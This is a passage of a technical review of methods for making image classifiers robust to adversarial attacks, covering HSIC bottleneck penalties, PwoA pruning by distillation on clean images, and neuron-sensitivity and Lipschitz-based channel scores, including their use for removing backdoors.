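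The accuracy gap between the one-step and ten-step attacks is also a possible sign of gradient masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats a very large gap between accuracy under FGSM and under AutoAttack as such a sign, because the gradient at the image then points in a direction that doesn't help the attack. Even with PGD in place of AutoAttack, the ResNet-18 with the HSIC penalty has a gap of almost 37 points, compared with about 3 for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 in the same experiments.

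Xu and colleagues then applied the penalty to one part of the VGG-16 at a time. Penalizing any one of the first four convolutional blocks gave at most 0.05% accuracy under PGD, while penalizing the last block or either of the first two fully connected layers gave between 3% and 10%. If the penalty worked by stopping perturbations as they enter the network, the early layers should have helped more. The pattern suggests, but doesn't prove, that the penalty acts near the output, where it could make the loss hard to attack without making the features stable.

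They also designed an attack that maximises the whole training loss, including the HSIC terms. It lowered the accuracy of the network trained without adversarial examples, but that network was still more accurate than one trained in the ordinary way. They conclude that bottleneck methods alone can't match adversarial training, but can improve it. Adding their full method to adversarial training raised the VGG-16's accuracy by about 3 points on average across five attacks, which did not include AutoAttack.

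Miklautz and colleagues ran the most direct later test of HBaR. They trained a ResNet-18 without adversarial examples on photographs of bears, elephants, giraffes and zebras, and attacked whole images with budgets of 1/255 and 2/255, at most a quarter of the usual 8/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.1% | 34.2% | 45.5% | 20.9% |
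| Weight decay | 94.3% | 40.7% | 53.5% | 29.3% |
| HBaR | 97.1% | 41.9% | 50.4% | 25.2% |
| H-SPLID | 97.9% | 58.9% | 60.4% | 48.8% |

HBaR is a little more robust than ordinary training, by 4 to 5 points under AutoAttack. It also beats weight decay under PGD, but weight decay does better under AutoAttack. Weight decay loses about 3 points of clean accuracy in doing so.

H-SPLID, the group's own method, does much better than HBaR. It splits the units of the last hidden layer into those the classifier uses and those it ignores, and applies separate HSIC penalties to the two sets. Its figures may still be too high, because these tests use the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised defences, which omits the gradient-free Square Attack.

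*Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2022), which uses another form of the bottleneck, checks for gradient masking with four simple rules, such as confirming that a one-step attack does less damage than PGD. Popovic and colleagues found that a broken defence could pass similar checks. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026), which also builds on the bottleneck idea, still treats adversarial training as the strongest baseline defence.

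Northeastern University's SPIRAL research group has published the weights of the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 it trained with HBaR and without adversarial examples, so anyone can easily run a better check by attacking the network with the full AutoAttack at 8/255. Until someone reports that result, the 34.85% is best treated as an upper limit on the network's robust accuracy.

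## Pruning a robust network without adversarial examples

*Pruning Adversarially Robust Neural Networks without Adversarial Examples* (Jian, Wang and colleagues) introduces PwoA, which prunes an adversarially trained network using only clean images and applies the HSIC penalty from HBaR during pruning. At a pruning rate of 4x, the CIFAR networks keep more than 90% of their robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Nearly all of this comes from training the pruned network to copy the original's outputs, and the HSIC penalty adds about one point. PwoA chooses which weights to remove by ordinary magnitude pruning.

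The method is meant for cases where one group publishes a robust network that took a lot of compute to train, and another group wants to run it on a small device but lacks the compute for adversarial training. Fine-tuning the pruned network with the ordinary loss doesn't work here. When Jian and colleagues removed half the weights of a robust CIFAR-100 network and fine-tuned it this way, its accuracy under AutoAttack fell to zero.

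### Copying the outputs of the robust network

Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. In PwoA the teacher $T$ is the original robust network and the student $h_\theta$ starts as a copy of it. Both networks process the same clean image, and the student minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_D(\theta) = \tau^2\,\mathbb{E}_X\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(h_\theta^{\tau}(X),\,T^{\tau}(X)\right)\right]$$

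The superscript $\tau$ means that each network divides its logits by a temperature $\tau$ before turning them into probabilities. PwoA uses a temperature of 30, which makes the probabilities almost equal. For example, teacher logits of (4, 2, 0) give probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2% at a temperature of 1, but 36%, 33% and 31% at a temperature of 30.

The factor $\tau^2$ magnifies the small differences that remain. At a high temperature, the loss for one image with $k$ classes is approximately

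$$\frac{1}{2k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} d_j^2$$

where $d_j$ is the gap between the two networks' logits for class $j$, after subtracting each network's average logit. The student therefore has to match the teacher's logits for every class, including the unlikely ones.

Suppose the student's logits for the same image are (6, 1, −1). Both networks predict the first class, but the student is more confident. If that class is correct, the ordinary classification loss is 0.14 for the teacher and 0.008 for the student, so ordinary training favours the extra confidence. The distillation loss is about 1, and it pushes the student back towards the teacher's less confident prediction.

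PwoA adds the HBaR penalty $\mathcal{L}_H$ and a limit on the number of weights in each layer:

$$\min_\theta\; \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_D(\theta) + \mathcal{L}_H(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\theta_l\|_0 \le \alpha_l \;\text{ for every layer } l$$

Here $\|\theta_l\|_0$ counts the nonzero weights in layer $l$. The objective uses labels only in the part of the HSIC penalty that raises each layer's dependence on the label. Jian and colleagues choose the constants so that, after the first epoch, the HSIC penalty is a tenth the size of the distillation term.

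### How PwoA chooses which weights to remove

Gradient descent can't enforce a limit on the number of nonzero weights, because keeping or removing a weight is a yes-or-no choice. PwoA uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits the problem in two. It keeps a dense set of weights $\theta$, a sparse set $\theta'$ that obeys the limit, and a running total $u$ of the differences between them. It then repeats three steps:

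1. Train $\theta$ by gradient descent on the PwoA loss plus $\sum_l \frac{\rho_l}{2}\|\theta_l - \theta'_l + u_l\|^2$, which pulls the dense weights towards the sparse ones.
2. Set $\theta'_l$ to the $\alpha_l$ largest entries of $\theta_l + u_l$ in absolute value, and set its other entries to zero.
3. Add $\theta - \theta'$ to $u$.

The second step is a projection, which finds the closest set of weights that obeys the limit. Zeroing an entry adds its square to the distance, so the projection zeroes the smallest entries.

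The parameter $\rho_l$ controls the strength of the pull. It starts at 0.01 and grows by a factor of 1.35 each round until it reaches 1, after 16 rounds. The weights can therefore move freely at first but must later stay close to their sparse version.

In a layer with weights (0.9, −0.5, 0.3, 0.1) and a limit of two nonzero weights, the first projection keeps 0.9 and −0.5, and $u$ becomes (0, 0, 0.3, 0.1). If the loss then holds the third weight at 0.3 against the pull towards zero while the second shrinks to −0.4, the next projection compares 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 with 0.4 and keeps the third weight instead of the second. The projection can therefore restore a weight it removed earlier if the loss keeps that weight from shrinking.

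After 50 epochs, PwoA fixes the mask by keeping the largest entries of $\theta$ itself, without $u$. It then trains the remaining weights on the same loss for another 100 epochs (20 on MNIST). PwoA therefore prunes by magnitude. It uses distillation and HSIC only as training penalties and never scores a weight by its sensitivity to perturbations.

Jian and colleagues did not test how much ADMM matters. One could test this simply by removing the teacher's smallest weights in one step and then fine-tuning the rest with the same distillation loss. If the pruned network were just as robust, PwoA would amount to magnitude pruning with a good fine-tuning loss.

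PwoA removes the same share of weights from every layer. The pruning is unstructured, so it mainly saves memory. Jian and colleagues leave structured pruning to future work.

### What each part of the loss contributes

Jian and colleagues pruned three robust networks with four different losses, all on clean images. The MNIST network is a LeNet. The two CIFAR networks are WideResNet-34-10s, which have about 46 million weights each, and their training method was LBGAT, a kind of adversarial training in which an ordinary classifier guides the robust one. Accuracy under AutoAttack, with a budget of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR, was:

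| Dataset (unpruned accuracy) | Pruning rate | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss and HSIC | Distillation | Distillation and HSIC (PwoA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (91.57%) | 4x | 0.00% | 47.49% | 89.28% | 90.00% |
| | 8x | 0.00% | 40.71% | 86.48% | 87.37% |
| | 16x | 0.00% | 13.04% | 76.00% | 77.21% |
| CIFAR-10 (52.61%) | 4x | 0.00% | 0.00% | 48.26% | 49.03% |
| | 8x | 0.00% | 0.00% | 44.87% | 46.09% |
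| | 16x | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.01% | 43.33% |
| CIFAR-100 (28.93%) | 4x | 0.00% | 0.00% | 25.52% | 26.44% |
| | 8x | 0.00% | 0.00% | 23.34% | 24.20% |
| | 16x | 0.00% | 0.00% | 20.11% | 21.43% |

The ordinary loss removes all robustness at every pruning rate. It also raises clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the teacher's 88.24% to 93.59% at 4x, so the network probably goes back to using the useful but non-robust features that adversarial training had suppressed.

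Adding HSIC to the ordinary loss helps on MNIST, but not on the two CIFAR datasets. On CIFAR-10 at 4x, it raises accuracy against 10-step PGD from 2.47% to 8.45%, but accuracy against AutoAttack is zero. This fits later tests of HBaR, in which much of the robustness gained without adversarial examples disappeared under other attacks or training recipes.

Distillation alone preserves most of the teacher's robustness. HSIC adds another 0.72 to 1.32 points across the nine settings, or 1.0 on average. This is slightly more than the average gain of 0.6 points that Wang and colleagues got by adding HBaR to adversarial training.

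A gain in all nine settings is unlikely to be due to chance, though its size is uncertain. Jian and colleagues did not repeat the runs, reasoning that every run starts from the same pretrained weights. They also tuned the constants for each result, which slightly favors PwoA because it has two more constants than distillation alone.

They report that HSIC also improves clean accuracy in every setting, but their table shows accuracy falling in two cases, both at 4x, by 0.18 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on MNIST.

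To explain the gain, Jian and colleagues plot HSIC between the input and the last hidden layer. The layer depends much less on the input after PwoA than after pruning with the ordinary loss. The plot doesn't include a network pruned with distillation alone, which was nearly as robust as PwoA, so the lower dependence could be due to the distillation.

Knowledge distillation usually combines the teacher's outputs with the ordinary classification loss. PwoA omits the classification loss because it reduces robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100 at 4x pruning, adding it with a weight of 0.01 lowered robust accuracy from 26.44% to 25.31%, and a weight of 0.1 lowered it to 22.52%. With a weight of 1, robust accuracy fell to 0.08%, even though the distillation term had a weight of 1,000. Clean accuracy meanwhile rose from 60.92% to 78.66%.

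### Comparison with the teacher and with small dense networks

PwoA preserves robustness but does not add any. On CIFAR-10, the pruned network's AutoAttack accuracy is 3.6 points below the unpruned teacher's at 4x pruning, 6.5 below at 8x and 9.3 below at 16x. Measuring only clean accuracy would miss this loss, because clean accuracy doesn't fall, and at 16x it is 88.51%, slightly above the teacher's.

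Pruning a large network is only worthwhile if the result is better than a small network trained directly. Jian and colleagues built versions of the WideResNet with fewer filters in each layer, so that each had about as many weights as a pruned network, and trained them for 100 epochs on 10-step PGD examples. The pruned networks were more robust in every case. At 16x compression, their accuracy under AutoAttack was 10.47 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 7.35 points higher on CIFAR-100, which puts the small networks at about 33% and 14%.

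The small networks were also trained differently from the pruned one. They learned from ordinary labels with standard adversarial training, whereas the pruned network came from a network trained with LBGAT. Training the small networks with LBGAT, or distilling the teacher into them, would show how much of the gap is due to pruning.

Another dense network makes the result at 4x look less impressive. One of the pretrained models that Jian and colleagues list is a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10. It has about 11 million weights, roughly the same as the WideResNet after 4x pruning:

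| Network | Approximate weights | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10, unpruned | 46 million | 88.24% | 52.61% |
| WideResNet-34-10, pruned 4x with PwoA | 11.5 million | 88.51% | 49.03% |
| ResNet-18, dense | 11 million | 84.10% | 49.43% |

The dense ResNet-18 is as robust as the pruned WideResNet, and ordinary hardware can run it at full speed because its weights aren't scattered. But the pruned network's clean accuracy is 4.4 points higher. The case for pruning is stronger at 16x, since the only dense networks of that size tested did much worse.

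### What the speed-up compares

Jian and colleagues claim that PwoA trains 4 to 7 times faster than the best adversarial pruning methods. They compare it mainly with AdvPrune, which uses the same ADMM procedure with an adversarial loss, and HYDRA, which learns an importance score for each weight under an adversarial loss. To trade robustness for speed, they varied the share of clean training images that each method replaced with 10-step PGD examples.

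For the CIFAR-100 WideResNet at 4x, the results on one V100 graphics processor were:

| Method | Adversarial examples | Training time | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPrune | 0% | 2.62 hours | 79.56% | 0.00% |
| HYDRA | 0% | 5.70 hours | 79.62% | 0.00% |
| PwoA | 0% | 9.33 hours | 60.92% | 26.44% |
| AdvPrune | 20% | 12.14 hours | 68.39% | 14.95% |
| HYDRA | 20% | 18.69 hours | 60.61% | 22.81% |
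| PwoA | 20% | 17.03 hours | 60.93% | 27.31% |

Without adversarial examples, PwoA is the slowest of the three methods but the only one that leaves a robust network. AdvPrune also uses ADMM, so PwoA's extra 6.7 hours must come mostly from running the teacher and computing the HSIC terms. Jian and colleagues do not report how long distillation takes without HSIC. If the HSIC terms account for much of the extra time, dropping them would make PwoA considerably faster and reduce robustness by about a point.

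PwoA prunes using only clean images. Its claimed speed-up is the time AdvPrune and HYDRA take to match its robustness, divided by the time PwoA takes. On CIFAR-10 they take 4 to 7 times as long. On CIFAR-100 they never match PwoA's robustness, so the speed-up can't be calculated.

The ratio depends heavily on how much robustness the comparison requires. For the CIFAR-10 WideResNet trained with LBGAT, HYDRA with 20% adversarial examples reaches 48.09% at 4x in 18.77 hours, within a percentage point of PwoA's 49.03%. That is probably only about twice PwoA's time, since PwoA should need about 9.3 hours for any WideResNet of this size and 50,000 training images. Much of the 4- to 7-fold difference in time therefore comes from gaining the last point of robustness.

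The claim applies only to 4x pruning. At 16x on CIFAR-10, HYDRA reaches 47.74% with 20% adversarial examples, while PwoA reaches 43.33% without any. HYDRA is also ahead at 16x on CIFAR-100, but only slightly (21.95% against 21.43%).

PwoA benefits from adversarial examples when the pruning rate is high. With 20% adversarial examples, its CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack rises by 2.0 points at 4x pruning, 4.0 at 8x and 5.1 at 16x. HSIC adds at most 1.3 points. If about 17 hours of training is feasible instead of 9, attacking some of the images is a better use of the extra time than refining the penalty.

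HYDRA may also be at a disadvantage in these tests because it uses TRADES as its adversarial loss. Jian and colleagues note that it does well on networks trained with TRADES and worse on those trained with LBGAT. When all training images were attacked, PwoA beat both competitors except on a WideResNet trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10.

PwoA's speed-up over a third method, APD, is much smaller. APD also prunes with distillation, but uses adversarial examples and a teacher that isn't robust. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 4x pruning, PwoA took 1.88 hours, compared with an estimated 2.46 for APD. Each PwoA epoch is more than three times faster, but PwoA runs 150 epochs and APD runs 60. PwoA reached 49.61% accuracy against 10-step PGD, compared with the 45.61% reported in APD's own publication.

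None of these times include training the teacher. The PwoA code comes with instructions to download the robust networks from other projects. Leaving out the teacher's training time is reasonable when comparing pruning methods that start from the same robust network, but it makes PwoA look faster than it is in any comparison of total training time.

Replacing 20% of the images with adversarial examples added 9.5 hours to AdvPrune's time, so replacing all of them would bring its 150 epochs to roughly 50 hours. At that rate, training a WideResNet teacher for 100 epochs takes about 33 hours. Adding this to both methods' times reduces the speed-up from 4–7 times to about 1.7–2.3 times.

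Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarially Robust Distillation* that distillation saves more time when one teacher serves several students. On the hardware of Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, a ResNet-18 took 1.66 hours to train normally, 18 hours adversarially and 3.83 hours by distillation on clean images. Distilling one robust network would therefore take 21.8 hours including training the teacher, longer than adversarial training alone. Distilling two students would take 25.7 hours in total, compared with 36 hours to train both adversarially.

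### Why clean images can carry robustness over

Goldblum and colleagues showed that a network can sometimes become robust by learning to match a robust network's outputs on clean images. They distilled an adversarially trained ResNet-18 into new networks using clean CIFAR-10 images. The teacher had 44.46% accuracy against 20-step PGD, a ResNet-18 student reached 40.13%, and a student with the small MobileNetV2 architecture reached 38.21%. Students of an ordinarily trained teacher had 0% accuracy.

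The outputs of a robust network evidently contain information that class labels lack. Seguin and colleagues tried to identify this information by altering the teacher's logits before distilling them. With unaltered logits, their ResNet-18 teacher produced a student with 30.4% accuracy against the first two attacks in AutoAttack.

Seguin and colleagues then kept only the top few logits for each image and shuffled the rest. Keeping the top three preserved almost 80% of the student's robustness, and keeping the top seven preserved 99%. Keeping only the top logit left 13.3%, which came from the teacher's mistakes. The teacher misclassified about 20% of the training images, and when the researchers corrected those predictions, robust accuracy fell to 0.1%.

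Robust networks also rank the wrong classes differently from ordinary ones. When Seguin and colleagues combined the logit values of a robust teacher with the class order of an ordinary one, the student had no robustness. This could explain why the classification loss is so harmful in PwoA, since it lowers the score of every wrong class regardless of the probability the teacher assigns to it.

A student can match its teacher's outputs on clean images and still respond differently to perturbations. Suppose the teacher computes $x$ and the student computes $x + 0.5\sin(2\pi x)$. Their outputs agree on the training inputs 0 and 1. If an attacker changes an input from 0 to 0.1, the teacher's output changes by 0.1 and the student's by 0.39, because the two functions have different slopes near 0.

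Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, make this argument for real networks. Near a clean image, a network's loss is roughly its value at the image plus the perturbation times the slope (the input gradient). Distillation matches the value but does not constrain the slope, so they added a penalty on the difference between the teacher's and student's input gradients. This needs extra gradient computations, but no iterative attack.

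They tested it with a WideResNet teacher and a MobileNetV2 student on CIFAR-10. The teacher, trained with TRADES, had 56.68% accuracy against 20-step PGD at 8/255:

| Student training | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | Distance between slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.82% | 0.00% | 4.10 |
| Distillation on clean images | 92.56% | 5.97% | 1.96 |
| Distillation and slope matching on clean images | 93.03% | 17.81% | 0.59 |
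| Distillation on attacked images | 91.65% | 20.73% | 0.57 |

Slope matching gets most of the benefit of attacking the images during training. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 0.003, it raised a ResNet-18 student's accuracy against 40-step PGD from 1.5% to 37.5%, and the student still reached 31.9% against AutoAttack. The teacher reached 59.4% against PGD and 42.5% against AutoAttack.

PwoA keeps a much larger share of its teacher's robustness without matching slopes, probably because its student begins with the teacher's weights. The student's outputs and slopes are therefore initially identical to the teacher's, the distillation loss is zero, and the network changes only as much as pruning requires. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Shao and colleagues, the students began with random weights and had to find a robust solution from outputs alone.

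Experiments on transfer learning, which adapts a trained network to a new task, support this explanation. In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) took a robust CIFAR-10 network, reset its last few blocks, and retrained them on clean images with ordinary labels. Robustness survived when they retrained only the last block or two, but dropped suddenly when they retrained more. A robust network holds much of its robustness in its features, and ordinary training on clean images can erase those features. To retrain the whole network without losing robustness, they used lifelong learning methods that keep a network from forgetting earlier learning. The distillation loss in PwoA probably plays the same role.

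Other methods copy internal features as well as outputs. *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching* (2022) transfers robustness between architectures this way. On a subset of ImageNet, its method trained about 18 times faster than adversarial training, and lost about 6% accuracy on clean images and 12% on attacked ones.

### When clean-image distillation should fail

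The clearest failures occur when the student is very different from its teacher. Goldblum and colleagues distilled two robust WideResNets into MobileNetV2, which has about a twentieth as many weights. One teacher had 45.75% robust accuracy and its student had 5.46%, while the other teacher had 56.61% and its student had 21.69%. The ResNet-18 teacher was less robust than either but produced a much better student. On CIFAR-100, a teacher with 28.36% robust accuracy produced a student with 1.30%, and giving the classification loss a weight of 5% reduced the student's robust accuracy to 0.02%.

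PwoA's student keeps the teacher's architecture, so these results don't apply directly. But they suggest that PwoA should get worse as pruning removes more of the student's original network, and its results at 8x and 16x are consistent with that.

A more specific risk is that the teacher has memorised its training images. Seguin and colleagues distilled the same network after different amounts of adversarial training. Teachers from epoch 20 produced students with almost 40% robust accuracy, while teachers from epoch 200 produced students with none, even though the later teachers were still robust. By epoch 200, the teacher was so confident on its training images that its outputs resembled plain labels. The students were trained only on those images, so they learned little more than they would have from labels.

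PwoA normally distils on the teacher's training images, so the same problem could arise. Starting from the teacher's weights should help, but a confident teacher gives the student less guidance once pruning has moved the student away from those weights. Anyone pruning a published network could first check its confidence on the training images. The five networks that Jian and colleagues pruned all came from methods with good published results, so their tests provide little evidence about teachers that memorise their training data.

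A confident teacher can also hurt a student that can't represent the features behind that confidence. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trained 60 robust networks for each of three architectures and counted the CIFAR-10 training images that all 60 misclassified. They found 8,979 for MobileNetV2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for WideResNet-34-10. They prove, for a two-layer network, that if the teacher is confident rather than uncertain on such images, the student memorises noise that eventually overwhelms the robust features it has learned.

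The result concerns distillation on attacked images, and pruned networks may behave differently from small dense ones. But if pruning enlarges the set of images that a network can't learn robustly, a teacher that is harmless at 4x could be harmful at 16x. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) finds that a more robust teacher does not always produce a more robust student, so the teacher with the highest AutoAttack accuracy may not be the best choice.

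Using clean images for the teacher is less of a problem. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) compared teacher features from clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images in a method that trains provably robust networks. At a perturbation budget of 2/255, the clean features gave better results, though the teacher still had to be robust.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

There does not seem to be a newer method that, like PwoA, prunes an existing robust network using clean images alone. Recent work on adversarial pruning mostly improves the choice of weights and still relies on adversarial examples. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which a method learns importance scores under an adversarial loss, prunes, and then fine-tunes adversarially. It criticises magnitude pruning for choosing weights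 without taking robustness into account. That criticism applies to PwoA's projection, though the distillation loss lets robustness influence the weights indirectly. *S2AP* (2025) changes how adversarial pruning methods search for importance scores, and it also uses adversarial examples.

*Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025) introduces CACTUS, which avoids attacks at pruning time by training a network to be provably robust to both input perturbations and later compression. Users can then prune the network, or store its weights at lower precision, to suit each device without retraining. This moves the extra compute into the original training, so it doesn't help someone who wants to prune an existing robust network.

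## Scores that rank units or weights directly

Some methods calculate a score for each unit or weight and prune by it directly, whereas PwoA removes the smallest weights and ANP-VS trains a random mask. The score can measure how much an attack changes a unit's output or how much the network depends on that unit. Removing the units that change most works well against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours planted during training. It has not worked against ordinary adversarial examples, because networks rely on many of the same units. Masking Adversarial Damage (MAD, 2022), the score with the best evidence, does roughly the opposite and keeps the weights that most affect the loss under attack.

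### Removing channels that depend little on the label

IB-RAR, the method of Xu and colleagues, combines the HSIC penalty with a mask on the last convolutional layer. The mask depends on the HSIC between each channel $f_c$ and the labels $Y$:

$$\phi_c = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{HSIC}(f_c, Y) \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $t$ is set so that the lowest-scoring 5% of the channels go. The score needs labels and clean images but no attack.

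The score measures a channel's relevance to the label, not how much the channel amplifies perturbations. A channel that an attacker can easily flip will survive if it predicts the label well on clean images, as the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues do. The mask also hardly compresses the network. In a VGG-16 it removes about 25 of the 512 channels in one layer, less than 1% of the convolutional weights.

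Xu and colleagues tested the penalty and the mask separately on CIFAR-10, without adversarial training:

| Training | VGG-16, clean | VGG-16, 10-step PGD | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, 10-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 89.99% | 0.10% | 92.19% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary loss and mask | 89.41% | 0.16% | 92.41% | 0.00% |
| HSIC penalty | 92.03% | 12.39% | 93.32% | 3.85% |
| HSIC penalty and mask | 91.50% | 35.86% | 93.13% | 5.37% |

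The mask does nothing without the penalty because, as Xu and colleagues explain, ordinary training doesn't separate informative channels from uninformative ones clearly enough. With the penalty, the mask adds 23.5 points on the VGG-16 but only 1.5 on the ResNet-18.

The 25 channels contain almost no information about the label, so they seem unlikely to be responsible for 23 points of robustness, and a stronger attack suggests that they aren't. Under the attack that Xu and colleagues designed against their own training loss, the VGG-16's accuracy fell from 35.86% to 15.38%. That is only 3 points above the penalty-only network's accuracy under ordinary PGD, and that network might also do worse under the stronger attack.

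Even 15.38% is probably too high. The same attack gave 22.64% when run for 100 steps instead of 10, although extra steps should help an attacker. Neither version of the attack seems to find the worst perturbations reliably, and there is no AutoAttack result.

Adding IB-RAR to adversarial training raised the accuracy of a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 under PGD from 42.45% to 45.09% with standard adversarial training and from 43.92% to 44.13% with TRADES, but lowered it from 44.64% to 44.34% with MART. The ablation doesn't cover adversarial training, so the mask's share of the gains is unknown.

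Some of the baselines for IB-RAR are weak. On CIFAR-100, the adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 had 9.74% accuracy under 10-step PGD, and IB-RAR raised this to 16.60%. Wang and colleagues measured 20.91% for the same architecture and type of training, even though they used AutoAttack, a stronger attack. One of the attacks also failed on the ResNet-18, lowering accuracy only from 75.05% on clean images to 74.09%.

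### Measuring how far an attack moves each channel

*Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) scores each channel by how far an attack moves its output. This score is essentially the vulnerability score of Madaan and colleagues, and it also depends on scale and requires attacking every image. Zhang and colleagues call the top 10% of channels in a layer its sensitive neurons.

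Perturbation-sensitive channels help cause wrong predictions. Each channel in the layer before the logits adds its output times its weight to the logit of the class the attacker is aiming for. On CIFAR-10, the rankings of channels by this contribution and by sensitivity had an average correlation of 0.43.

Zhang and colleagues then weakened the most sensitive 10% of channels in an ordinarily trained VGG-16 by multiplying their outputs by a factor below 1. In a control network, they weakened an equal number of channels chosen at random from the rest. At a factor of 0.95, the two networks were about equally accurate on clean images, and the one with weakened sensitive channels was more robust. At about 0.7, that network could no longer classify even clean images, while the control network still could.

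Pruning corresponds to a factor of zero, so removing the top 10% from this network without retraining would severely damage it. Suri and Evans found the same problem with their score.

Zhang and colleagues therefore keep the sensitive channels and train them to be more stable. They add a penalty on the distortion of these channels to the adversarial training loss and fine-tune the later layers of the network. To test whether the choice of channels matters, they also applied the penalty to all channels and to a random 10%. For a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the results were:

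| Channels under the penalty | Clean accuracy | 10-step PGD | NAttack (gradient-free) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (adversarial training) | 85.1% | 37.4% | 42.6% |
| All | 85.2% | 37.9% | 43.4% |
| Random 10% | 83.5% | 35.5% | 43.3% |
| Most sensitive 10% | 86.0% | 39.6% | 44.5% |

Choosing the most sensitive channels gives the best result in every column. The gradient-free attack damages all four networks less than PGD does, so there is no obvious sign of gradient masking.

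The comparison with all channels may be unfair. The penalty sums the distortions instead of averaging them, so it is much stronger when it covers every channel, unless the group adjusted the penalty's weight. Re-selecting the sensitive channels after each epoch made little difference (39.4% under PGD), so one scoring pass on an ordinary network seems to be enough.

This is better evidence for a sensitivity score than anything in the ANP-VS experiments. However, it supports using the score to choose where to apply a penalty, and it provides little evidence about pruning because the finished network is as large as before.

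Zhang and colleagues also tried dividing each channel's distortion by the size of its clean output. In the twelfth convolutional layer of the ordinary network, this ratio was 1.54 before the ReLU and 20.59 after it. The increase must come from dividing by very small clean outputs, the usual weakness of relative distortion, because a ReLU can never increase the absolute difference between two inputs. Zhang and colleagues instead conclude that ReLU layers amplify errors.

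### Bounding the amplification from the weights

Vulnerability and neuron sensitivity both depend on the attack used to measure them. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) avoids this dependence by using only the weights to calculate a limit on how much each channel can amplify its input.

This limit is a bound on the channel's Lipschitz constant, the most that it can magnify a change in the image. When one function feeds into another, the combined constant is at most the product of the two. A ReLU has a constant of 1. A linear layer with weight matrix $W$ has a constant equal to its spectral norm $\sigma(W)$, the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. The change that reaches layer $l$ is therefore at most the change in the image times the spectral norms of all the earlier layers. Unit $k$ in layer $l$ multiplies what it receives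 by its own weights $w_k$, and the resulting change can't exceed the length of $w_k$ times the length of the incoming change. Together, these steps give

$$\|F_k^{(l)}\|_{\mathrm{Lip}} \le \|w_k^{(l)}\|_2 \prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma\left(W^{(i)}\right)$$

Every unit in a layer shares the same product, so ranking the units within a layer only requires $\|w_k\|_2$. In the earlier example, unit A has weights (2, −2) and scores 2.83, and unit B has weights (1, 0) and scores 1. The perturbation (0.1, −0.1) has a length of 0.141, so A's output can change by at most 2.83 × 0.141 = 0.4, which is how much it changed.

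Zheng and colleagues score a convolutional channel by folding batch normalisation into its weights, arranging them in a matrix with one row per input channel and one column per filter position, and taking the matrix's spectral norm. This approximates the channel's true Lipschitz constant, which would take much longer to compute. They remove every channel whose score is more than $u$ standard deviations above its layer's mean, with $u = 3$ on CIFAR-10.

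This criterion prunes in roughly the opposite order to magnitude pruning. It also has the same rescaling problem as vulnerability, since dividing A's weights by 8 reduces A's score to 0.35.

Zheng and colleagues designed the method to remove backdoors. An attacker who can tamper with the training data adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some images and labels them all as, say, "aeroplane". The trained network behaves normally on clean images but tends to classify any image with the trigger as an aeroplane. Averaged over seven such attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the pruning cut the trigger's success rate from 98.72% to 2.81% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.67 points. The pruning took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor and used no images.

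It beat methods including Wu and Wang's Adversarial Neuron Pruning (2021), which also removes backdoors and is unrelated to ANP-VS despite the shared initials.

Zheng and colleagues did not test the method on ordinary adversarial examples, and there are reasons to doubt that it would help much against them. The channels that detect a backdoor trigger have a far higher Lipschitz bound than their neighbours. Lowering the threshold usually removed the backdoor well before clean accuracy suffered, so the network didn't need those channels. Ordinary adversarial perturbations aren't tied to a planted pattern, and experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that the network needs the channels these perturbations move most.

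The threshold also removes very few channels from a network without outliers. If the scores in each layer followed a normal distribution, about 0.13% would lie more than three standard deviations above the mean, or about 6 of the 4,224 channels in a VGG-16. Pruning at 4x or 10x would require a much lower threshold, which would remove many channels that the network uses.

Finally, a lower Lipschitz bound does not prove that a network is more robust. Removing a channel deletes rows or columns from the weight matrices, which can never raise a spectral norm, so the bound falls or stays the same even if the channels are chosen at random. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) uses a similar bound, which also cannot rise as pruning proceeds, to argue for pruning in reinforcement learning. For image classifiers, measured robust accuracy usually falls with heavy pruning, so the bound must omit something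 important, such as the margin between the logits, which can shrink faster than the distortion does.

### Keeping the weights that robustness needs

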